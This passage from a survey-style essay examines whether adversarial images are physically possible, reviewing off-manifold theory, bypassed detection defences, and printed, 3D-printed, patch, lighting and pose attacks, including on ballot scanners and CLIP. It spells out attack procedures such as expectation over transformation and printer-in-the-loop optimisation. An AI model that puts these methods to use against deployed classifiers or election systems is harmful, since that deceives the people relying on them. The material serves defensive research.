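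On the spheres, adversarial points have the same probability density as every other point on their sphere, and Gilmer and colleagues conclude that no feature could identify them. This doesn't carry over easily to images. For MNIST, the researchers constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images and lay 6.59 from a digit on average. An actual network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away. Digits allow much more robustness than the spheres do, and much more than the network achieved. *From Approximation to Emergence (2026)*, a textbook on deep learning theory, considers whether the geometry of spheres explains practical adversarial examples and answers "likely not by itself".

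### Curves with a known label

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, wanted data as exact as the spheres, but made of images that people can judge. They generated pictures of curves and trained a classifier to tell whether a curve crosses itself. A code of 1,200 numbers determines 100 points along the curve, and a program uses these points to compute both the 60 × 60 pixel picture and the true label. After any change to the code, the researchers could recompute the label instead of assuming that it had stayed the same.

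A standard network, ResNet-34, trained on about 66 million pictures, roughly 55 times as many as ImageNet has, labelled 98.75% of new pictures correctly. Most of its mistakes were on hard cases. An estimated 53% of the misclassified pictures lay very close to the true boundary between the two classes, compared with 6% of all pictures.

An attack on the pixels reduced the accuracy to 12.86%, although it changed a typical pixel by less than one step out of 255. It worked about as well on easy pictures as on hard ones. The most effective attack on the code reduced the accuracy only to 94.8%, and the misclassified pictures it found were closer to the true boundary than ordinary pictures were. Larger changes to the code didn't help the attacker, because they tended to produce a curve that had a different true label or was easier to classify.

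Kindermans and Staats call the errors on the manifold "excusable", because people find many of those curves ambiguous too. The errors off the manifold are the ones that make adversarial examples look absurd. This experiment supports Wachter and colleagues' suggestion, since nearly all of the blatant errors came from pictures that the program couldn't have drawn.

To test whether leaving the manifold caused the errors, the researchers also trained a new network on curves with random noise added to every pixel, so that slightly perturbed pictures no longer fell outside the training data. This network was 92.84% accurate under the same attack on pixels. The researchers calculated that being off the manifold accounted for 92% of the successful attacks. The new network's remaining errors were again mostly on difficult curves. As with ImageNet's exclusion of drawings, which images counted as "real"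 depended on what researchers chose to put in the training set.

Kindermans and Staats don't expect noise to solve the problem for photographs. Noise had helped less in earlier experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which have far fewer images than their curve collection and less certain labels. For example, one ImageNet photograph prominently shows both a dog and a pile of cherries. Like sensor noise, lenses and file compression make the boundary of the set of natural images less sharp.

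### Why detection and repair failed

If adversarial images are improbable, a defender might detect them or move them back towards the natural ones. Song and colleagues tried the second approach with PixelDefend, which goes through an image value by value and replaces each with whichever value within 16 steps of the original is most probable under the PixelCNN. The classifier then labels the repaired image. At ε = 8, this raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy under the strongest attack they tried from 0% to 46%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%.

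Those attacks targeted only the classifier. Song and colleagues also tried to attack the repair step and the classifier together, but the gradients became too small to use as they passed back through the repair. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, got around this problem and reduced the accuracy of a classifier with PixelDefend to 9% at the same ε. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier gave no more protection than adversarial training alone.

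Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had already bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). According to Song and colleagues, one of these methods estimates how densely the training data surround an input. Such an estimate is close to a direct test of whether an image is off-manifold.

These failures show that a defender can't rely on a particular program to assign adversarial images a low probability. An attacker who knows about the program can search for an image that gets past both it and the classifier. The failures don't show that ordinary adversarial images were already on the manifold, because the attackers made new images to beat each defence. The new images needn't be natural either, because a PixelCNN is a neural network trained on a limited number of photographs, and an attacker can exploit its mistakes as well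 as the classifier's.

Kindermans and Staats therefore consider the idea behind these defences sound and blame their failures on the difficulty of learning an accurate manifold. Their experiment supports this for curves. For photographs, any failure could be explained this way, since one can always say that the approximation of the manifold was inaccurate. The claim that adversarial photographs are off-manifold is well supported for standard attacks and the approximations tried so far, but nobody has tested it against the real manifold.

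### When adversarial examples are unavoidable

Some theorems imply that, under certain conditions, any classifier has adversarial examples, however well it is trained. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) examined whether real images meet those conditions.

One theorem, by Shafahi and colleagues, treats an image as a point in a cube with n dimensions, where each value runs from 0 to 1. It applies to any class to which the classifier assigns less than half of the cube. Let U be the highest probability density that the class reaches anywhere, and let r be the length of the perturbation. Then a random image of that class is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within r, with probability at least

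1 − U · e^(−πr²)/(2πr).

If m is the mean squared change per value, r² equals n·m. For a fixed m, the exponential term shrinks rapidly as images get larger, so adversarial examples become practically certain as long as U stays bounded.

U stays bounded only if the class spreads out over the cube. If natural images lie near a thin sheet, they occupy a tiny volume, so their density there must be very high. The same thinness that makes it meaningful to call an image off-manifold therefore undermines the theorem. Pal and colleagues report a related result, that robust classification requires at least one class to be concentrated in this way, in a volume that shrinks exponentially with n.

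Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated these volumes for photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures. They fitted a box around the images of each class and wrote its volume as e^(−λn). The average λ for seeds rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, and it also rose with resolution in the other collections. The theorem gives a guarantee only if πm is greater than λ. Even for the class with the lowest λ, 0.66, the typical change would have to be almost half of the range from black to white. Actual attacks needed changes of about 1% of that range or less.

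Their estimates probably exaggerate how concentrated the classes are. The method needs more images than there are dimensions, so they made at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering a few hundred originals. But the theorem would remain uninformative even if the true λ were a hundred times smaller. Concentration also doesn't guarantee robustness, because the classes must be far enough apart, which nobody has been able to check for natural images.

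Larger images are nevertheless easier to attack in practice. The researchers trained 192 networks on the same pictures at four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, and recorded the mean squared change needed to fool each network on 90% of the images it had labelled correctly. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the change needed to fool the most robust network at each size fell about sixfold for food pictures and more than twentyfold for AI-generated ones. For food, the typical change per pixel value fell from about 4.5 to 1.9 steps out of 255.

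Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. The curve experiment provides some evidence on this question. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the width and height of their pictures, attacks on pixels became more effective, but the best attack on the code became less effective, lowering accuracy by about one percentage point instead of four. The larger pictures had four times as many pixels but still showed curves drawn from the same kind of code, so all the added directions led off the manifold.

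## What survives printing and photographing

Tests against the manifold depend on a substitute for the set of natural images. A more direct way to test whether a camera could record an adversarial image is to print it, photograph the print and check whether the classifier still gets it wrong. Such photographs can fool classifiers, and Browne and Swift's reply relies partly on this. How often they do depends heavily on which attack made the image.

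### An office printer and a phone

The best-known test is by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. They attacked Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, in three ways:

- *Gradient-sign method.* This changes every pixel value by the full ε in a single step.
- *Basic iterative method.* This changes each value by one level at a time and recalculates the gradient after every step. At ε = 16, it takes 20 steps.
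- *Least-likely-class method.* This also takes small steps, but towards the class that the network considers least probable for the original image, so that a dog might become an aeroplane.

The last method repeats

x′ ← clip(x′ − sign(∇ₓL(x′, y_least))),

where y_least is the least probable class, and "clip" keeps every value within ε of the original and between 0 and 255. It makes finer patterns than the gradient-sign method and works better on digital files. At ε = 16, it reduced the network's accuracy on one random sample to 1.0%, while the gradient-sign method reduced it to 36.3% on another.

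Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and adversarial versions of each picture on the same sheet, using an office printer at 600 dots per inch, and photographed the sheets with a Nexus 5X phone. QR codes in the corners let software straighten each photograph and cut out the pictures as squares of the original size. If the software couldn't find a code, they discarded the whole photograph, and they usually lost 3% to 6% of the pictures this way. They held the phone roughly straight in ordinary indoor light but didn't control the angle or distance carefully, because they wanted variation that might destroy patterns that depend on exact pixel values. They also did nothing to help the perturbations survive.

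Each condition began with 102 images. In one set of experiments, the researchers chose these at random. In the other, they preselected images that the network labelled correctly when clean and wrongly when perturbed, with at least 80% confidence in the wrong label. An attacker who can choose which picture to display would probably select images the same way.

### The destruction rate

To measure the damage done by printing and photographing, Kurakin and colleagues defined the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial examples that stop working. Let c(x) be 1 if the classifier gives image x its true label and 0 otherwise, and let T stand for printing, photographing and cropping. Then

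d = Σ c(x) · [1 − c(x′)] · c(T(x′)) / Σ c(x) · [1 − c(x′)],

where both sums run over all the test images. The denominator counts the images that the classifier got right when clean and wrong when perturbed. The numerator counts those among them that it gets right again after T.

For preselected images, the destruction rate is the share of pictures with a usable photograph that the network labelled correctly from that photograph. The published percentages for the least-likely-class method at ε = 16 are consistent with 84 correct labels out of 96, a rate of 87.5%. For the gradient-sign method, the percentages are consistent with 5 out of 99, or 5.1%.

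The table gives destruction rates for both sets of images. The last two columns show the network's accuracy on photographs of the randomly chosen images.

| Attack | Destroyed, random images | Destroyed, preselected images | Accuracy, clean prints | Accuracy, adversarial prints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-sign, ε = 16 | 12.5% | 5.1% | 79.8% | 36.4% |
| Gradient-sign, ε = 4 | 46.7% | 32.4% | 72.5% | 52.9% |
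| Basic iterative, ε = 16 | 40.4% | 60.0% | 72.9% | 49.0% |
| Basic iterative, ε = 4 | 52.4% | 77.5% | 63.7% | 48.0% |
| Least-likely-class, ε = 16 | 72.2% | 87.5% | 71.1% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely-class, ε = 4 | 90.3% | 91.9% | 76.8% | 75.8% |

Most of the coarse one-step patterns survived at ε = 16, but most of the finest patterns didn't. Preselection raised the survival rate of examples made with the gradient-sign method but lowered it for both iterative methods. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods reach high confidence through subtle adjustments between pixels, which printing and photographing disrupt.

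Even the low survival rates for the finest patterns are too high, because the destruction rate counts a picture as surviving if the network gives the photograph any wrong label, including errors that printing would have caused without a perturbation. For the least-likely-class method at ε = 4, the network was almost as accurate on adversarial prints as on clean ones. With preselected images at ε = 2, it was slightly more accurate on the adversarial prints (93.1%) than on the clean ones (92.2%). These figures show no sign that the perturbation still had any effect.

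Kurakin and colleagues also altered 1,000 digital images in simpler ways to find out which changes destroy adversarial examples. Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the examples made by the gradient-sign and basic iterative methods, and fewer than 20% of those made by the least-likely-class method. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed many more, up to 80% or 90% for the iterative methods. These changes disturb fine detail, which would explain why the coarser patterns survive better.

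People who cite the experiment often leave out this difference between attacks. For example, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) says the experiment showed that the perturbations were "robust to the transformations". That is a fair description of the gradient-sign results at ε = 16, but not of the others.

### Moving the camera

Lu and colleagues objected that Kurakin's group had photographed flat sheets from roughly one position, whereas a camera on a car sees a road sign from many distances and angles. They therefore tested YOLO, an object detector, which is a program that finds and labels the objects in a scene. They cropped stop signs from 100 photographs, perturbed them, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the prints were smaller than real signs, these distances correspond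 to a few metres on a road.

The perturbations were large (ε = 51 for the gradient-sign method), yet the destruction rate for the iterative attack rose from 32% at 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres. These rates are consistent with 21 of 65 signs and 24 of 28, counting only signs that YOLO recognised from an unperturbed print at the same distance. The 86% comes from a small sample because YOLO missed most of the unperturbed prints at 1.5 metres.

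Distance doesn't always weaken an attack. Lu and colleagues also attacked a traffic-sign classifier, using coarser perturbations. The destruction rate for the gradient-sign method fell from 70% to 22% when the camera moved back, though the lower figure may reflect only 2 of 9 signs. They conclude that a perturbation works best at a particular distance.

They then attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely mislabelled the perturbed signs. In one run it labelled a sign as a sports ball in two frames but was correct in all the others, so a majority vote over the frames would have given the right label. Lu and colleagues argue that if nobody could make examples that work from most viewpoints, adversarial examples might be only "a curiosity with little practical impact".

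Their results show that the attacks they used were unreliable, but not that better ones were impossible. They acknowledge that their attack on the detector wasted effort on irrelevant outputs, such as the positions of boxes around objects. Also, a picture that fools a classifier only from half a metre away is still an image that a camera can record, even if it poses little danger to a driver.

### Making perturbations that last

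An answer came within days. Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post for the AI company OpenAI, agreed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. Enlarging an adversarial picture of a cat by just 0.2% was enough to bring back the label "tabby cat" in place of "desktop computer". But the search can allow for such changes. If y′ is the wrong label that the attacker wants, the search looks for a small δ that minimises

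the average of L(t(x + δ), y′) over random transformations t,

where each t might rescale, rotate or shift the picture. The result has to work across the whole range of views. According to Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*, a printed picture of a kitten made this way passed for a monitor or a desktop computer from several angles and distances. The same idea later produced a 3D-printed turtle that fooled a classifier. In December of the same year, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, reported physical objects that fooled detectors, although they needed large perturbations.

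In 2019, Jan, Messou and colleagues published a larger comparison, *Connecting the Digital and Physical World*, based on more than 3,000 photographs. They attacked Inception v3 using 102 ImageNet pictures and ε = 30, with the least probable class as the target for each picture. Every attack they tried reached its target on every digital picture. The table shows the results when they photographed the prints from the front.

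| Pictures | Network gives the target label | Network gives the true label |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 97% |
| Ordinary iterative attack | 0% | 69% |
| Search over simulated views | 78% | 3% |
| Search with simulated printing and photographing | 91% | 0% |

The ordinary attack almost never produced its target label in the photographs, succeeding for only 1% of pictures even at ε = 70. But the network still mislabelled 31% of the attacked pictures, compared with 3% of the clean ones. Whether a perturbation survives therefore depends partly on whether the attacker wants one particular wrong label or will accept any.

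For the method in the last row, Jan and colleagues trained a network on 200 pairs of digital pictures and photographs of their prints to predict how a new picture would look after printing and photographing. They added the perturbation to this prediction and searched over simulated views as Athalye had done. The examples also worked with a different phone (90%) and a different printer (97%), but less well on three other classifiers (35% to 54%). At a viewing angle of 45 degrees, the examples reached the target 62% of the time, compared with 33% for the search over views alone.

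However, ε limits only the change from the predicted photograph, so the total change from the original picture can exceed 30 steps. The prediction also removes some of the original detail, which Jan and colleagues think makes the pictures slightly easier to attack.

In 2024, researchers tried putting the real printer and camera inside the search instead of simulating them. The search uses the photograph to work out how to change the digital picture:

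1. Print the current adversarial picture and photograph the print.
2. Give the photograph to the classifier and calculate which pixel changes would increase the loss.
3. Apply those changes to the digital picture, as if printing and photographing had left it unaltered.
4. Repeat with the new picture.

The third step is an approximation because nobody has an exact formula for how each printed dot affects each recorded pixel. Earlier physical attacks often allowed perturbations of any size, which left obvious or strange patterns. The researchers report that their method quickly produces physical adversarial examples with perturbations people can't see, and they tested it with photographs of prints and in a driving simulator. This suggests that even faint perturbations can survive if the search accounts for printing.

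### Scanned ballot papers

Much larger tests have since used small greyscale pictures of the ovals, or bubbles, that voters fill in on ballot papers. The classifier has to tell a blank bubble from a marked one. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found that printing and scanning greatly weakened the adversarial patterns, though some still worked. They explain that a laser printer can't print grey directly, so it imitates grey with patterns of black dots, a technique called dithering. This makes the scanned bubbles darker and noisier than the files. Printing and scanning also reduced the classifiers' accuracy on unperturbed bubbles from over 99% to below 90%. To restore it, the researchers put a denoiser, a network trained to remove printing noise, in front of each classifier.

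Kamal, Eada and colleagues printed and scanned 144,000 adversarial pictures for *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026). They tested four classifiers against six attacks at six strengths, with 1,000 pictures for each combination. The table gives accuracy for two of the attacks, at strengths that a panel of election-security experts judged imperceptible. One lets each pixel change by at most ε = 16, and the other limits the sum of absolute changes, the measure that Wachter and colleagues prefer.

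| Classifier | Largest change limited, digital | Largest change limited, printed | Sum of changes limited, digital | Sum of changes limited, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-20 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 97.1% |
| CaiT | 50.0% | 54.0% | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| Support vector machine | 50.0% | 58.3% | 50.0% | 60.3% |

With pixel changes limited to ε = 16, VGG-16 and ResNet-20 misclassified every digital picture but classified every printed one correctly. For CaiT, almost all of the attack's effect survived printing at the same limit. An accuracy near 50% often means that an attack makes all the blank bubbles look marked to the classifier but fails to make the marked ones look blank.

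The denoiser, which the attacks weren't designed to get past, may account for part of the recovery. A scanner is also an easier test than a hand-held phone in some ways, because its light and distance are fixed. These results support the general finding that an attack's success on digital files is a poor guide to its success on printed images, but they don't give a survival rate for colour photographs.

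Other recent work on printing has focused on larger, visible patterns. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) point out that a printer can reproduce only some colours and that distance removes fine detail. They detected no effect from the vehicle decals they printed.

### The recorded pixels

A photograph of an adversarial print differs from the original file. Jan and colleagues measured how much one round of printing and photographing altered 30 ordinary pictures. The mean squared difference was 1,789, or a typical change of about 42 steps per pixel value. That is more than their ε of 30 allows, yet the network still labelled 97% of the clean photographs correctly. As with random noise, the size of a change affects a classifier's output less than its pattern does.

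*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (Biton, Shams and colleagues, 2025) compares digital patches with photographs of the same patches printed as stickers. On average, 99.34% of the pixels differed, even with an industrial printer costing about $35,000. The team also photographed an unchanging indoor scene every 30 seconds. About 78% of the pixels differed between consecutive photographs, averaged over three cameras. With an iPhone 16, the largest pixel difference in each pair of photographs ranged from 33 to 78 steps, though most pixels may have changed far less.

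The surviving examples therefore show that a camera can record an array that differs from the attacker's but still fools the classifier, not that it could record the array the attacker designed. A photograph of a clean print doesn't match its file either, so this mismatch isn't specific to adversarial images.

Kamal and colleagues compared the printed pattern with the designed one for each attack and found that a closer match didn't predict whether the attack still worked. By two of their three measures, the attack with the closest match changed only a single pixel and had almost no effect after printing. This is weak evidence, though, because that attack had also had little effect on the digital files. Success presumably depends on whether the parts of the pattern that influence the classifier survive, which a general measure of similarity can miss.

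### Photographs of pictures

Adversarial images are possible inputs in the sense that a camera can record an image that fools a classifier in this way. One genuine survivor is enough to show this, even if the destruction rate is high. The clean prints help to identify genuine survivors by showing which pictures the classifier would have got wrong anyway. For the preselected gradient-sign pictures at ε = 16, the percentages fit 81 correct labels for clean prints and 5 for adversarial prints, out of 99 pairs. The network must therefore have labelled the clean print correctly and the adversarial print wrongly in at least 76 pairs. The same calculation for the least-likely-class method gives at least 8 pairs out of 96. The evidence is strong for coarse perturbations and much weaker for the finest ones.

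Software had straightened and cropped the photographs, so these test images weren't strictly natural. Kurakin and colleagues also held printed pictures up to a phone app that classified images from its camera. The app recognised a clean print of a washing machine but mislabelled adversarial versions, even though the researchers had designed the perturbations for a different network. This was a demonstration rather than a measurement, but it worked without the QR codes or the straightening.

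The attacker in these experiments has no access to the pixels that reach the classifier. The victim photographs "the physical object that the attacker chooses to display" (Kurakin et al.). An attacker can therefore put a printed adversarial picture in front of a camera, and the camera can record it. Browne and Swift's point about planted images depends on this.

Neither fact shows whether the depicted scene could exist. As with the printed panda, a photograph of a sheet of paper doesn't show that light from an actual washing machine could produce the faint pattern printed over its picture. Almost any picture that fits on paper would pass the same test, so we learn very little about the depicted scene when a picture passes.

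Someone who thinks adversarial images are unreal could therefore accept every result from Kurakin and colleagues but reply that the pattern entered the photograph only because someone had calculated and printed it, and that washing machines don't produce such patterns by themselves. This position is reasonable, but it is weaker than saying that the images come from no possible world. It concerns how the pattern got into the scene, and people print calculated patterns every day.

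The true label also raises a difficulty. To count the photograph as a natural image, Browne and Swift have to treat the sheet of paper as the scene. But to count "washing machine" as the correct answer, the researchers have to label what is pictured on the paper. If the right answer were "sheet of paper", the classifier would be wrong about the clean print too, and the perturbation would not have caused the error. The two descriptions are compatible, since a photograph can show both a sheet of paper and the washing machine pictured on it, but the photograph is natural because of the paper and the classifier's answer is wrong because of the washing machine.

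Painting the pattern on a washing machine's door would avoid this difficulty. The pattern would then be part of the machine's surface, and the camera would photograph the same scene that determines the correct label.

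## Objects and scenes that fool classifiers without any edit to the image

In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) 3D-printed the turtle mentioned earlier with an adversarial pattern on its surface, photographed it and gave the unaltered photographs to a classifier. The turtle exists, so a scene containing it is certainly possible. It is less clear how often such scenes fool a classifier, and how much they resemble the altered panda that began the dispute.

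### A pattern that works from every side

Athalye and colleagues extended the search over random views, which Athalye had used for the printed kitten, to solid objects, and named it expectation over transformation. Let x be the object's original texture, meaning the colours wrapped around its surface, and x′ the altered texture. The search looks for the x′ that maximises

the average over t of [log P(y′ | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))].

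Here t draws the object from a random view, y′ is the wrong label that the attacker wants, and P is the probability that the classifier gives it. The second term penalises visible changes. Its distance d compares colours on a scale designed to match how different they look to people, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The search repeats four steps:

1. Choose a batch of 40 views with different rotations, distances, positions and backgrounds.
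2. Draw the object from each view with the current texture.
3. Work out which changes to the texture would raise the average. This is fairly easy because, for a fixed view, each pixel of the drawing is a weighted sum of texture colours plus a constant.
4. Make a small change in that direction and choose a new batch, which may reuse up to 80% of the old views.

For objects they meant to print, Athalye and colleagues also varied the lighting and added camera noise. They shifted the colours at random too, because colour 3D printers are inaccurate.

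They first tested the method in simulation on ten objects, with 20 randomly chosen wrong labels for each. On average, Inception v3 gave the chosen wrong label in 83.4% of new views and the true label in 1.1%. With the original textures, it gave the true label in 68.8% of views. They then printed two objects and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it.

| Printed object | Chosen wrong label | Other wrong label | True label |
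|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, to pass as a rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, to pass as an espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network labelled unperturbed prints of both objects correctly every time, so the printing did not cause the errors. Many of the other wrong labels were similar to the target label, such as "revolver" and "holster" for the turtle. Two objects are a small sample, but the effect on each was large.

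With the printed washing machine, the scene was a sheet of paper but the correct label came from the picture on it. The turtle nearly removes this difficulty, although a plastic turtle is still only a model of a turtle. Adversarial eyeglass frames avoid it, because the wearer is an actual person and the true label is that person's name. Athalye and colleagues describe earlier work by Sharif and colleagues in which such frames made a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else in portraits taken from the front.

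Athalye and colleagues found that fooling a classifier from a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation. An image needs less change to fool the classifier under rotations of up to 30 degrees than under rotation, shifting and rescaling combined. By their measure of visible difference, the average change per pixel was about 100 times larger for the simulated objects than for flat images. People couldn't see some of the perturbations, but others were noticeable.

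### Patches and decals

An adversarial patch is a small, plainly visible picture that an attacker can place in almost any scene to make a classifier produce a chosen label. Brown and colleagues introduced it in 2017, using expectation over transformation to design the picture. The rest of the scene is unaltered. Anyone can print a patch as a sticker and put it on a table, so a scene with a patch in it is as possible as one without.

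The decal study by Shrestha and colleagues is evidence that such attacks can be much weaker in practice than they are in simulation. They designed decals for the roofs of vehicles seen from a drone. To find out which colours their printer could produce, they printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours. The printed colours were on average about 46% less vivid than the ones requested. They then restricted their search for designs to colours the printer could reproduce.

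This restriction didn't always weaken the attack. Compared with an evenly spaced set of colours, the printer's own colours made the decal more effective against three of six programs that label every pixel of an image, and less effective against two of four object detectors. Other requirements weakened the attack more. In one simulated comparison, an unrestricted decal succeeded 4.2% of the time, while one that had to be coarse enough for a drone's camera, use printable colours and stay close to an ordinary design succeeded 0.1% of the time.

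A decal that had to work on every vehicle was much weaker than one designed for a single picture. On 24 simulated pictures, unrestricted decals tailored to each picture made a program miss 47.0% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal, while a single decal for all vehicles made it miss only 6.5%. Shrestha and colleagues also compared each decal with an unoptimised one of the same size. Against detectors, the unoptimised decal accounted for between half and nine tenths of the apparent success.

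The physical test used printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles, photographed with and without the decal at distances scaled to imitate a drone's altitude. Of 24 pairs of photographs, 21 fell within the simulated range of altitudes. In all 21 pairs, the detector found the vehicle both with and without the decal.

If the true success rate is p, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − p)²¹. This falls to 5% when p is 0.133, so Shrestha and colleagues report 0.133 as an upper bound. The corresponding rate in simulation was 0.121, which would produce 21 failures about 7% of the time. The test detected no physical effect but couldn't rule out one as large as the simulation predicted. The bound also assumes that the pairs were independent, but they came from only seven camera poses. If pictures from the same pose always succeeded or failed together, the bound would rise to about 0.35.

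The only physical success came in a photograph taken from closer than the simulated range. Simulated attacks were also strongest at low altitude. Of the earlier studies that Shrestha and colleagues cite, two found that such attacks lose much of their strength in the physical world, while another reported that they do carry over to it. These findings don't make a vehicle with a decal any less possible, but they limit what anyone can conclude about how often one would fool a detector.

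### Changing the scene instead of the pixels

In *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017) asked whether an attacker could fool a classifier by changing the lighting or moving the object slightly, without the calculated patterns that paint and stickers still carry. They put a renderer, a program that draws a picture from a description of a scene, in front of the classifier. The attack changes the description, and the renderer computes the pixels.

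Their first renderer let them change the direction each point of a surface faces, the lighting, and the material. No pixel value could change by more than 18 steps. The table gives results for ResNet-34 on 233 pictures of objects, with their measure of visibility converted to a typical change per pixel value.

| What the attack could change | Success | Typical change |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 99.57% | 0.8 steps |
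| Surface directions | 88.41% | 1.4 steps |
| Lighting | 14.16% | 4.3 steps |
| Material | 3.43% | 8.1 steps |
| Surface directions, lighting and material | 94.85% | 2.4 steps |

Changing surface directions worked almost as well as changing pixels because the attack could set the direction separately at every point in the image. That freedom also makes it less certain that the result could exist, because directions that look reasonable one by one may not fit together into any actual surface, like the bars of a Penrose triangle.

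Zeng and colleagues then used a more realistic renderer and changed only an object's colour, position and rotation and the lighting. Out of 102 pictures, these attacks succeeded on 14 against AlexNet and 6 against ResNet-34, while attacks on the pixels succeeded on 99 and 102 respectively. The search had to estimate gradients by trial and had a limited number of steps, so a better search might find more successful attacks, though the pixel attacks succeeded under the same limits.

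They also ran the test in reverse. They took adversarial images made by changing pixels and searched for surface directions, lighting and materials that would reproduce them. AlexNet gave the rendered images the wrong label in only 8 cases, and the true label in most of the others. This is the most direct evidence that ordinary changes to a scene don't produce these patterns, although the renderer was imperfect and the search could have missed a solution.

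Zeng and colleagues point out that changing each pixel separately does have a physical equivalent, which is changing how much light each point of the surface reflects. The altered panda image could therefore show a panda with very faint and precise paint on its fur. This makes the scene possible in principle, but it does not establish that anyone could apply such paint or that a camera would record it accurately enough.

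### Coloured light

Light can add a pattern to a scene without printing. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, used a triangle of coloured light described by nine numbers: two for position, one for size, three for colour and three for the corners. They searched for an effective triangle by starting with 50 random ones, then combining and altering the most effective for up to 200 rounds.

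In simulation, the triangle reduced the accuracy of four versions of CLIP from 93–98% to 11–36%. An earlier attack that imitates natural patches of light reduced accuracy by at most 3 percentage points on the same pictures. The simulation added the triangles to image files, so these figures only estimate the effect of real light.

For the physical test, Zhao and colleagues shone a torch through a coloured plastic sheet and a paper cut-out. Models that had described the scenes correctly without the light mistook a backpack for a vase and a computer mouse for a remote control. The results are mostly individual examples. Simulated light had fooled OpenAI's version of CLIP most often, but real light was less effective against it than against some of the other models. The triangle of light is plainly visible, though a passer-by might take it for a reflection.

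### Familiar objects in strange poses

Moving an object becomes a very effective attack when the picture can change by more than the slight amount Zeng and colleagues allowed. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered detailed 3D models of 30 objects, such as a school bus and a traffic light, in random positions and rotations. Inception v3 labelled 83.23% of ordinary views correctly, but in random poses its median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09%.

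That figure exaggerates the weakness somewhat. Some random poses put the object far away or so close that only part of it is visible, and Alcorn and colleagues accept that not every pose has a clear label. But small changes in pose also caused errors. Starting from poses the network got right, Alcorn and colleagues changed one pose parameter at a time. The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically 8 to 10 degrees, depending on the axis, and moving the object sideways by two pixels could be enough.

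AlexNet mislabelled 99.9% of the poses that Inception v3 had mislabelled with high confidence, and ResNet-50 mislabelled 99.4%. Training AlexNet on strange poses reduced its error rate on the objects used in training from 99.67% to 6.7%, but it still mislabelled 89.2% of poses of new objects. Alcorn and colleagues also found that Inception v3 mislabelled real photographs of vehicles in unusual poses, including an overturned school bus. Road accidents produce such scenes without anyone having to calculate them.

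The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) places this work on the boundary between adversarial attacks and the more general problem of how classifiers handle inputs unlike their training data. An attacker may choose the pose, but the change doesn't have to be small.

Some later models handle strange poses much better. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed people and models 147 pictures of objects and asked them to choose between two labels for each, so guessing would score 50%. On rotated objects, people scored 98.9% and the best of five vision-only networks scored 70.1%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, although other multimodal models of the time did much worse.

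Ollikka and colleagues chose nearly half of the rotated pictures because those pictures had fooled another network, which put the tested networks at some disadvantage. On the other rotated pictures, the best vision network scored 82%, while people were still nearly perfect.

### Unmodified photographs

The clearest examples of possible scenes are photographs that nobody arranged or edited. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected 7,500 of them as ImageNet-A. They downloaded pictures of 200 ImageNet classes from websites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, and kept only those that ResNet-50 misclassified and for which its confidence in the true label was at most 15%. They then selected clear pictures by hand. They started with 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 of which passed the ResNet-50 filter, and kept 80.

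Many of the errors seem to come from the background or from one striking feature. Networks associated snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. They classified different frames of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

ResNet-50's low score is expected, since the photographs were selected because they fooled it. More importantly, they also fooled networks that weren't used to select them. The table compares early results with those that *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives for five image encoders. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% of normal photographs of these classes right.

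| Classifier | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17% |
| Adversarially trained network | 1.68% |
| ResNet-50, first trained on about 14 million images | 11.41% |
| DeiT-base, a later design | 28.2% |
| Five encoders in the 2025 report | 69.3% to 87.3% |
| People (estimate) | about 90% |

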